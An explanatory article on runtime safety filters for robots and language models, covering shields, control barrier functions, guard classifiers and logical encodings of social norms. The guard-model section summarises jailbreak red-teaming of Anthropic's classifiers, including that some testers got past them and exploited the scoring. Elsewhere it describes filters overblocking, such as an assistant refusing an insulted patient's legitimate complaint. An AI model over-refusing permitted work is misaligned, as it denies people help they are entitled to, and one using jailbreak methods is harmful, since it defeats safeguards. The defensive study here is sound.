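# Runtime filters for soft, context-dependent norms versus hard safety constraints

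## What a runtime filter is and how a social norm differs from a safety limit

A runtime filter checks what an autonomous system, such as a robot or a language model, is about to do and can stop or change it. The part of the system that chooses actions or words, which engineers call the policy, proposes a movement, a sentence, or a call to another program. The filter compares this proposal with a rule before the system acts. Because the filter is separate from the policy, engineers can change a rule without retraining the policy.

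Engineers understand such filters best where the rule is a physical limit, such as a minimum distance or a maximum force. People also expect machines that work among them to follow social norms. A robot that delivers medicines around a hospital must never hit anyone. Except in an emergency, it should also keep its distance, stay quiet at night and not interrupt conversations. A chat assistant must never help anyone build a weapon, but it should also be tactful and treat an offensive word differently depending on who uses it and why. For example, a patient repeating the insult that a stranger shouted at her is not insulting anybody. Whether one kind of mechanism can handle both hard limits and social norms is an open question, and the answer depends on what the mechanism does and what a social norm is.

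### From proposal to execution

The filter works in a cycle of proposal, check, response and execution. Suppose the hospital robot's policy proposes passing a nurse at walking speed through a narrow gap. The filter checks this movement against its rule, using the robot's current estimate of the nurse's position. It may then allow the movement, change it (same route, half the speed) or block it. The motors execute the filter's output, the nurse moves, and the cycle repeats. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper about language-model agents that send email and move money, describes similar responses for software: blocking an action, rewriting it or escalating it. Blocking an action can leave a problem unresolved. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot that may not carry a mug into a restricted area. The robot is still holding the mug, and needs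 a suitable surface to put it on and a way to reach it.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, put robots and language models into one scheme, and draw a line between detecting a violation and preventing one. A classifier that flags a cruel reply after the user has read it has only detected something. Prevention requires a rule that removes the reply from the available choices beforehand. In their notation the policy π gives each action *a* in state *s* a probability, and the filtered system follows

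π_filtered(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · 1{a is admissible in s},

where the last factor is 1 for admissible actions and 0 for all others. If the robot's policy gives 0.6 to squeezing past the nurse, 0.3 to going round and 0.1 to waiting, and the filter rules out squeezing past, the other two scale up to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy's preferences survive among whatever remains.

All this assumes that the filter can evaluate the rule. The important limitation, according to *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of methods for authorising robot actions, is that the action, state and constraint must all be in a form the filter can process. Sensors can estimate the distance to the nearest person, but to apply "do not interrupt", the filter must estimate whether two people are talking, and perhaps whether their conversation matters more than the delivery. Context consists of such facts outside the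 action itself: the place, the people, the purpose and what happened earlier.

### Hard constraints and soft norms

A hard constraint is a rule that should hold in every case and has a clear test for violations. A soft norm is a social expectation that comes in degrees, has exceptions, and depends on who is present and why.

The distinction between hard and soft rules differs from the one between physical and social rules. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide robot safety into action safety (collisions, joint limits, forces), decision safety (whether the behaviour makes sense in the situation) and human-centred safety (whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy). One of their examples of decision safety is that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. This rule is close to absolute,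 but no collision limit covers it, and a filter needs some knowledge of toys and stoves to apply it. The assistant's rule about weapons is similarly hard, in that nobody wants exceptions, even though recognising a disguised request may take judgement. Kim and colleagues accordingly propose two checkpoints, a decision gate that screens plans and an action gate that screens motor commands. They are less hopeful about fixed rules for human-centred safety, because perceived safety is subjective, varies with context and person, and changes as people get used to the robot.

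For the norms themselves the most useful definition comes from Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. A norm, for them, is an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given community and context, provided that enough members both demand this of each other and actually do it. They write it as

N = ⟨S, C, A, Df, P⟩,

with S the community, C the context, A the action, D the kind of demand (to do or not to do), f its force, and P how far people in fact comply. The demand separates norms from habits: many people take milk in their coffee, but they do not require it of each other, whereas they do require each other to queue. The definition also separates norms from values, which are ideals that many different actions can serve. By that standard "be tactful" is nearer to a value, and somebody has to break it down into particular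 norms before a filter can check it. Ribino and Lodato, who built a robot that reasons about politeness, model politeness as a goal without clear-cut criteria of satisfaction. Their robot never finishes being polite. It keeps doing things that contribute, such as apologising when it bumps into someone or giving up its seat to an elderly person.

Four properties set soft norms apart from hard constraints: degree, dependence on context, exceptions, and disagreement about what the norm requires.

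### Degree

Most formal treatments of norms, including deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), sort actions into required, permitted and forbidden. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle asked whether people distinguish finer levels than these. Across four studies, English speakers recruited online ranked or rated words that people use to teach each other norms. In the last study, 190 participants (after exclusions) imagined joining a new community and hearing someone describe a behaviour with one of these words. They then rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly the community wanted the behaviour or wanted to deter it. Five prohibition words marked distinct levels: "frowned upon" averaged 4.25, "objectionable" 5.89, "unacceptable" 7.31, "barred" 9.47 and "forbidden" 10.58. Prescription words also formed five levels, from "suggested" at 5.36 to "required" at 10.30.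 The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap within either list.

These judgements are about words rather than conduct, and Malle leaves open whether the steps are equal in size or whether "unacceptable" means the same for every kind of act. But people agreed on the order far too closely for the words to be synonyms. A filter whose rule has only the values "allowed" and "prohibited" must treat "frowned upon" as one or the other, and either choice loses the difference in degree.

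Ramnauth and colleagues try to make the check account for how far a reply falls short. Each of their rules has a tolerance, which they call rigidity. In their worked example, a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50, so a reply scoring 0.47 falls short by 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05, which they would use for a conversational norm, the filter sends the reply, perhaps with feedback to make the model slightly warmer next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, the near-hard setting, the filter rejects it and the model must try again. A reply scoring 0.21 fails at both settings. The scheme distinguishes small lapses from large ones, but it assumes that empathy can be measured to two decimal places, and the filter must still either send or reject each reply.

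### Context

The best evidence on how settings bring norms to mind comes from Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. In their first study, 119 people each saw pictures of four everyday scenes from a pool of eight, which included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a public restroom. They had up to a minute per scene to type what people are supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. The researchers took the ten most frequent answers of each type for each scene and counted how many appeared only for that scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions.

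A second study, with just over 320 people after exclusions, tested recognition instead of free recall. Participants saw a scene and 14 candidate actions, seven from the answers for that scene and seven from the answers for other scenes. They pressed a key to say whether each norm applied.

| | Accepted, norm from this scene | Accepted, norm from another scene | Time to accept, this scene | Time to accept, another scene |
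|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Seeing a picture of a library seems to bring "be quiet" to mind before anyone asks. Prohibitions show no such advantage, and people appear to retrieve them one at a time, once someone has suggested the action. People were even slower to respond to prohibitions that belonged to the scene than to those that didn't, but an ongoing replication found no difference, so that result may be due to chance. Eight rather distinct scenes are a small sample, and the researchers note that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind. The high acceptance of norms from other scenes also suggests that the first study somewhat overstated how specific norms are to each scene.

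This asymmetry makes filtering harder, because blocking suits prohibitions, while the norms most closely tied to a setting mostly require an action. If the robot enters a patient's room without announcing itself, the violation is the missing announcement, and there may be no movement to block. A language filter can enforce such norms more easily because it always has a reply to inspect and can reject one that lacks a required element, as the empathy rule does. A robot's filter would have to treat silence and standing still as proposed actions too.

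*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists culture, environment, task, individual differences and relations between people as things that can change which behaviour is right. Some tasks even call for maximising the likelihood of entering someone's personal space, while others call for minimising it. The delivery robot should keep away from people in the corridor but must come close to the nurse waiting for the medicine.

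Current models are much better at following a local norm than at discovering it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models as newcomers in small simulated communities, each with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to use, and marked every violation publicly. The best model, Claude Opus 5, later completed its task without any violation in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when it was told the rule. Similarly, in *NormAct* (2026), which tests simulated robots on unspoken norms, compliance with the norm of staying out of private rooms rose from 0.7% without any hint to 71.3% with a specific one. These experiments tested policies, but a filter has the same problem, because it cannot check a proposed action against a norm that nobody has given it.

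### Exceptions and disagreement

A norm can apply and still be outweighed, as when one lies to save a life because the strong demand to save a life outweighs the moderate demand not to lie. Malle, Rosen and colleagues expect a competent robot to resolve such conflicts by comparing the strength of the norms. They handle smaller exceptions by dividing contexts more finely. Their nurse-assistant robot begins with "be quiet in a patient's room", then learns to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication. More such exceptions could be added with no obvious end. In the running example, "do not interrupt" lapses when a patient has stopped breathing, but "never hit anyone" still holds when the robot is in a hurry.

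People also differ over what a norm requires. In the first study by Malle and colleagues, an average of 27% of participants named each of the ten most common prohibitions for a scene, compared with 37% for prescriptions. These figures overstate the disagreement, because someone who doesn't mention a rule within one minute may still accept it. In the recognition task, which is a fairer measure, about one answer in six denied that a prohibition applied, even though it was among those other people had named most often for that scene. The participants were mostly white Americans looking at familiar places. Patients and staff from several countries on a hospital ward would presumably agree less. Kim and colleagues point out that several people around one robot can place conflicting demands on it at the same time.

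### Regimentation and sanctioning

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs share an environment, have long distinguished two ways of implementing a norm. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), call them regimentation and enforcement, though later authors often call the second one sanctioning. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while sanctioning leaves them possible but penalizes them. If the rule is that passengers must pay, a ticket barrier is a form of regimentation and an inspector who issues fines is a form of sanctioning.

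*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example of a norm enforced by a fine. Cars on a 10-kilometre road must stay below 15 km/h or pay €10,000, but the operator also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. The trip takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h, so drivers who obey the rule miss that target. The operator can rewrite the rule, or cut the fine to €5 and let more drivers break it. If speeding were physically impossible, the operator could only rewrite the rule. Sanctions can also have exceptions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that fines an agent for an unmet obligation unless that agent is in an emergency.

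A filter that blocks actions is a form of regimentation, and Yan and colleagues classify the agent designs in their review that filter out norm-violating actions this way. Regimentation is the right tool for the rule against hitting people, because no later penalty undoes an injury. It has two drawbacks for soft norms, which *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, describes. Regimentation assumes that someone can implement the constraint, and it leaves no room for circumstances in which one ought to break the norm, such as driving above the speed limit in an emergency. A person who faces a fine can break the rule in an emergency and accept the fine, but a robot with a blocking filter can break it only if the designer foresaw that emergency and wrote an exception into the rule.

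### Two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a violation that it lets through, as when the robot clips a visitor's heel or the assistant explains a step in making a nerve agent. A false positive is an acceptable act that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Overblocking occurs when the filter acts on a false positive and stops or changes acceptable behaviour. For example, the robot carrying urgent medicine waits outside a room because two colleagues are chatting in the doorway, or the assistant refuses to help the insulted patient write her complaint because it quotes the insult. Ramnauth and colleagues report this pattern from research on toxicity filters, where methods trained on a classifier's feedback suppressed harmless language and flagged expressions that were appropriate in context.

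For a hard constraint, evaluators can count a filter's false positives and false negatives, at least in principle, because everyone can agree afterwards whether the robot touched a visitor. For a soft norm, the count depends on whose judgement is used. If five people in a ward think the robot should have waited for a conversation to end and one thinks it should have spoken up, a filter that stopped it from speaking was correct according to the five but produced a false positive according to the sixth.

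## How filters enforce a crisp prohibition

Engineers enforce rules such as "never hit anyone" with three main kinds of filter. A shield, computed from a formal rule and a model of the environment, removes actions that could lead to a violation. A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach an unsafe state. A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model, that scores text and blocks it if the score is too high. Shields and barrier functions come with mathematical proofs, whereas guard models are backed only by test results.

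### Shields

Shield synthesis computes a shield from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule against collisions as G(¬collision), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". This is a safety property, meaning a finite record of events is enough to prove a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules with deadlines also qualify. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, but "the drone must eventually arrive" is not, because the drone could still arrive later. A shield can therefore enforce some duties as well as prohibitions, such as "announce yourself within five seconds of entering a room" for the hospital robot.

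The second ingredient is a model of the environment, normally a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A state might be the positions of the robot and a nurse on a grid. Engineers leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery's destination, because large models make the computation slow or impossible.

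The computer then works out the risk of every action in every state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, whose toolkit TempestPy automates the process, use in essence this formula:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action *a* in state *s*, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that the robot can achieve from s′.

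Suppose the robot's policy proposes squeezing past the nurse. There is a 0.1 probability that she steps into its path, in which case the probability of a collision is 0.6 even with the best braking. If she stays where she is, the robot gets through safely. The collision risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Going round her might have a risk of 0.02, and waiting 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield masks squeezing past her and leaves the other two actions available.

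For rules that tolerate no risk, engineers drop the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent. The 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues describes the calculation as a backward search, which starts with a list of the states in which a violation has occurred. The search then adds every state from which the environment could force the robot into a listed state, whatever the robot does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot out of the listed states.

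A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if its risk is too high. The replacement might be braking, the safest available action, or the safe action that the policy ranks highest. A pre-shield needs a policy that can accept a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield works with any policy.

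When the threshold is above zero, the total risk can exceed it, because the shield checks one action at a time and small risks accumulate. In an example from the 2025 overview, the probability of a violation should be at most 0.1 over four steps. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 0.1 risk of violation. The shield permits the risky action every time, since the agent could still act safely afterwards. If the agent takes it all four times, the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

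*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as safe if it keeps the total probability of a violation within a set limit for every policy, and as permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. The paper proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that is both safe and permissive.

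The proof needs only five states. Suppose the risk limit is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each of which offers a harmless action and a disastrous one. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 1. When the agent proposes the disastrous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. A shield that permits the action in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

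A classical shield is both safe and permissive when the rule it enforces allows no violations. If a designer writes a soft norm as a rule that the robot may break occasionally, the shield must either block some acceptable behaviour or give up its guarantee.

Zero tolerance can still be very restrictive. In a small slippery corridor with a pit, Heck and colleagues found that the classical, zero-tolerance shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01 on the probability of a violation, a widely used type of per-action shield left that probability at 0.479, the same as with no shield. Their new shield, which takes the agent's history into account, reduced it to 0.010 and allowed 79% of choices. That was only two percentage points more than the classical shield allowed in the same task.

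In tests, shields helped agents a lot during training, when they make most of their mistakes. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, either without a shield or with one set to a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. They plot violations as curves and don't give exact rates. With either threshold, the shielded agent fell in only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to earn a reasonable reward. In a second environment, with a patrolling adversary and a risk threshold of zero, only the shielded agent learned to avoid capture reliably.

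*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar task. An agent crosses a simulated city where a military zone is always forbidden and pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. The shield evaluates whole stretches of the route, up to the next intersection, instead of single steps. Even while it was still learning its risk estimates, the shield cut total violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose between the same stretches, and by 83% compared with an agent penalised for violations during training.

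### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function, a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The aim is that a robot that starts in the safe region never leaves it, a property known as forward invariance (*Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, 2024).

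Some earlier methods required that h never decrease. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticises this condition as too restrictive inside the safe region. Under it, a robot ten metres from a person could not move any closer to her. The modern condition lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further.

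To turn this into a limit on commands, engineers need to know how the robot moves. If its motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the condition becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)),

as *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states it. The first term is the rate at which h would change without any command, and the second is the effect of the command. The filter then solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints:

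minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to the condition above.

The solution is the permitted command closest to the requested one. A request that already meets the condition passes unchanged.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving straight towards a stationary person and must stay at least 1.0 m away. If d is the distance in metres, then h = d − 1.0. When the robot approaches at speed u, the distance shrinks at that speed, so ḣ = −u. The simplest choice for α is a constant gain times h. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition is −u ≥ −h, which simplifies to u ≤ h. At 1.6 m, h is 0.6, so the speed limit is 0.6 m/s. If the policy requests 1.0 m/s, the program minimises (u − 1.0)² subject to u ≤ 0.6, and the robot moves at 0.6 m/s. The table shows the result of the same request at other distances.

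| Distance (m) | h | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Requested (m/s) | Executed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 (backs away) |

If the policy keeps requesting 1.0 m/s, the robot slows down smoothly. One second after the 1.6 m mark it is 1.22 m from the person, and after three seconds it is 1.03 m away. In theory it never quite reaches 1.0 m. A gain of 2 per second would raise the limit at 1.6 m to 1.2 m/s, so the filter would pass the request unchanged at that point. The gain determines how late and how sharply the robot brakes, but the minimum distance stays the same.

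The condition is also no stricter than necessary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) includes a proof that, for a bounded safe region with a well-behaved boundary, h meets the condition whenever some controller can keep the system inside. The example assumes that the command sets the robot's speed directly, but on real robots it may set the acceleration. The robot then needs time to slow down, and the simple condition is insufficient, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes for commands that affect h only through higher derivatives. For these systems, engineers use higher-order barrier functions, which also account for how quickly the distance is changing.

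### Guard models

Nobody has a formula for "help with building a chemical weapon", so developers describe the prohibition in words and train a classifier to recognise violations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built the best-documented example.

They began with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

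A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. They also added ordinary harmless questions that contractors had written.

With this data they trained two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer. To choose the cut-offs, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points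 to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a dataset of real chats.

The first version resisted jailbreaks but refused too many requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying and did not find one. But this prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

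The researchers then built an improved version with an expanded allowed list and new cut-offs. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. In a public demonstration, four participants got past all eight forbidden questions within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

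The successor system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, differs in two main ways. It scores each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and it works in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses the internal activations of the model it protects and so costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more expensive classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then decides whether to refuse. The researchers compared four systems:

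| System | Cost of computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate was measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline is the original's 0.38-point increase, which was not statistically significant. Compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of the previous generation, the drop is only about a third. The reduction in cost is much larger, and the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The robustness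 estimate is less certain because it is based on one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of testing.

These results show that a guard model can enforce a hard prohibition in a commercial product with little overhead. But nobody can prove that the next jailbreak will fail, whereas a shield's proof covers every policy if its assumptions hold.

### What the guarantees assume

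The guarantees of shields and barrier functions hold only if the model is correct, violations can be identified with a yes-or-no test, the filter can observe the relevant facts, and a safe action always exists. Guard models have no formal guarantee, but they depend on similar conditions, any of which can fail when the rule is a social norm.

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. In the distance example, the filter assumed the person was standing still. If she is walking towards the robot at 1.0 m/s, the filter still lets the robot approach at 0.6 m/s when they are 1.6 m apart, and they are less than 1.0 m apart within half a second. With a correct model, the condition would be u ≤ h − 1.0, and the robot would have to back away at 0.4 m/s or faster.

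Engineers can partly relax this assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a shield based on a learned model that allows for uncertainty about the probabilities, though the true probabilities must still lie within the model's range. A guard model depends on its training examples in a similar way, because it may fail on requests unlike any of them. A filter for "do not interrupt" would need a model of conversation, including whether a pause means someone has finished speaking.

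The second assumption is that every outcome either breaks the rule or does not. A shield's model marks each state as safe or unsafe, and a barrier function sets the boundary between them at h = 0. Probabilistic shields also need this division. The shield of Ascari and colleagues multiplies the policy's preference for each action by the probability that the action is safe, rather than blocking actions outright. The result reflects uncertainty about whether the agent will break the rule, but not how serious the violation would be.

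Even the rule about weapons needed a somewhat arbitrary line. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a violation if it scored at least half as many points for harmful detail as an answer from an unguarded model. They found that participants mostly exploited this scoring, for example with vague questions and very long answers, instead of defeating the classifiers. Still, a complete set of instructions for a weapon is a violation wherever the line is, whereas people could reasonably disagree about most cases of "stay quiet at night".

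The filter also needs access to the facts the rule refers to. A shield can keep the robot out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, as the 2025 overview points out. Ascari and colleagues explicitly assume that the rules are correct and the sensor readings are free of noise. If the hospital robot's sensor overestimates every distance by 0.2 m, the filter will let the robot come within 0.8 m of people while reporting that it has kept to the limit. Sensors also have a limited range. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes a barrier constraint that fades out beyond that range, so that the filter does not change the requested command when the robot is far from an obstacle.

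A filter can still work when the right action depends on context, as long as it can observe that context. In the simulated city, the right route depends on whether it is school time, and the shield handles this easily because school time is a two-valued variable that the agent can read. In a conversation, no sensor provides the context as a variable like this.

The last assumption is that a safe action always exists. A control barrier function is valid only if, in every safe state, the motors can carry out some command that satisfies the condition. If the person is walking towards the robot and a wall stops it from backing away, no available command satisfies the condition. Some engineers soften the constraint so that the program still has a solution.

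Shields have the same problem when no action is safe enough. The 2025 overview recommends lowering the safety requirement where possible, and TempestPy falls back on the least risky actions. Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 paper instead sets the threshold relative to the safest action available, so the shield always permits at least one. The robot can then keep moving, but the shield no longer limits the risk to a fixed level.

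A system with a guard model for weapons can always refuse without breaking the prohibition, because a refusal never helps anyone build a weapon. But refusing can itself violate a social norm, for example when the assistant won't help an insulted patient with her complaint.

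## Writing a social norm as a rule a filter can check

Designers can write a norm for a filter in the temporal logic used in shields, in a logic made for norms, or in ordinary language. Temporal logic can handle exceptions but not duties that arise after a violation. Logics made for norms can handle both, but only if someone supplies every relevant fact. Ordinary language is the easiest to write, but filters that use it still make many mistakes.

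### Obligations in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes what happens, whereas a norm concerns what ought to happen. If a robot makes a noise one night, "The robot is quiet every night" becomes false, but "The robot ought to be quiet at night" stays true and the robot has violated it. Researchers have therefore disagreed about whether temporal logic can express norms.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), distinguish two ways a formula might express a norm. It might represent the obligation itself, which they prove no formula can do, or it might describe all the behaviour that complies with the obligation, which they show formulas can often do.

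Their proof concerns linear temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false of a path (a sequence of states). They write O(p | q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory". A path violates this norm if it contains a state where q is true and p is not, and otherwise complies with it. But nobody can violate a permission. If the robot may play music in the afternoon, it breaks no rule by playing music or by staying silent.

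Temporal logic cannot have an obligation operator that makes a formula such as "quiet is obligatory at night" true of exactly those paths that comply with it. Suppose it had one, and take a path on which the robot is always quiet at night. The path complies, so the formula is true of it. The negation of the formula should mean that quiet is not obligatory at night, which is a permission to make noise. Nobody can violate a permission, so the path complies with the negation too, and the negation must also be true of it. But a formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same path. The argument's only assumption about the environment is that the robot can obey at least one obligation in it.

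The proof requires truth to match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. Without that requirement, the result would no longer behave like an obligation, whose negation should be a permission. For example, the negation of the obvious candidate, "it is always quiet at night", is "at some point it is night and not quiet", which describes a violation.

### Describing compliant behaviour

A shield doesn't need an operator for obligation, because it only has to identify which paths comply. O(p | q) can be written as G(q → p), which means "always, if q, then p". The night-time norm becomes G(night → quiet).

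Exceptions take more work, since one temporal-logic formula cannot override another. The designer has to build each exception into the condition:

G((night ∧ ¬emergency) → quiet).

In words, the robot is quiet whenever it is night and there is no emergency. The same method settles conflicts between norms. If answering a patient's question takes priority over silence, the condition becomes "night, no emergency and no question". Neufeld and colleagues call this tedious but not impossible, and offer an algorithm that does it automatically.

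The designer first writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which allows defeasible rules, meaning rules that hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. "At night, be quiet" and "in an emergency, noise is allowed" can therefore be separate rules, and the designer can add a third later without rewriting either. The logic also has rules such as "a spoken announcement counts as noise", which connect the wording of a norm to facts the robot can observe.

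The algorithm then goes through every combination of the relevant yes-or-no facts. For each combination, a theorem prover works out which obligations apply and whether the robot is meeting them. If the robot is failing to meet an obligation, the algorithm adds that combination to a list of bad states. The final formula forbids every state on the list.

The night-time norm involves three facts (night, emergency, quiet), which give eight possible states. Four are in the daytime, two are emergencies at night, and two are nights without an emergency. The only bad state is a night without an emergency when the robot is not quiet, so the algorithm produces the same rule as the formula above.

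Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Ten facts give 1,024, 20 give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. This growth is less of a problem because the algorithm has to run only once, before training. In the dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) measured an average of 1.1 milliseconds for the theorem prover to draw its conclusions from a set of rarely more than 50 rules. At that speed, 20 facts would take about 19 minutes, 30 would take two weeks and 40 would take 38 years. Facts that no norm mentions can be left out, but a hospital ward could easily need more than 30, since recording whether each patient is asleep takes one fact per bed.

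Neufeld and colleagues prove that the resulting formula is correct for norms about states, but they can't guarantee this for norms about actions. Their formulas refer only to states, so an action must be described by the change it causes. In Neufeld's example, a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. Suppose the formula represents "sound the horn" as "the car is swerving now and is not swerving a moment later". Under this formula, a driver who sounds the horn without effect violates the norm, while a driver who does nothing complies if the other car corrects itself. Apologies would be at least as difficult to represent, because an apology may change nothing that the robot's sensors record.

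### Duties that arise from a violation

Many social norms include instructions for when someone has already broken a rule. "Do not interrupt; if you must, apologise" contains a main duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only once the main duty has been broken. Suppose that saying "excuse me" while interrupting counts as an apology. A designer could then ask for full compliance with both duties:

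G(¬interrupt) ∧ G(interrupt → apologise).

But a robot that never interrupts automatically satisfies the second half, so the formula is equivalent to G(¬interrupt), which doesn't include the apology. If the robot can't avoid interrupting, every available action violates the formula. Even a shield that falls back on the least risky action would rank saying "excuse me" and interrupting silently as equal, because both have a violation probability of 1.

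The alternative is weak compliance, which also accepts paths on which the robot breaks the main duty but makes up for it. The formula is then just G(interrupt → apologise), which no longer contains the main duty, so the robot may interrupt people any number of times as long as it apologises every time. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens with any such pair of duties if no other norms interact with them.

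Weak compliance is acceptable where the second duty compensates for the violation, as when a library charges a fee for late books. It is unacceptable in the best-known puzzle about these obligations, the "gentle murder" paradox: you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. The second duty does not make gentle murder permissible. The problem is that a contrary-to-duty obligation ranks non-compliant paths, while a temporal-logic formula only sorts paths into compliant and non-compliant.

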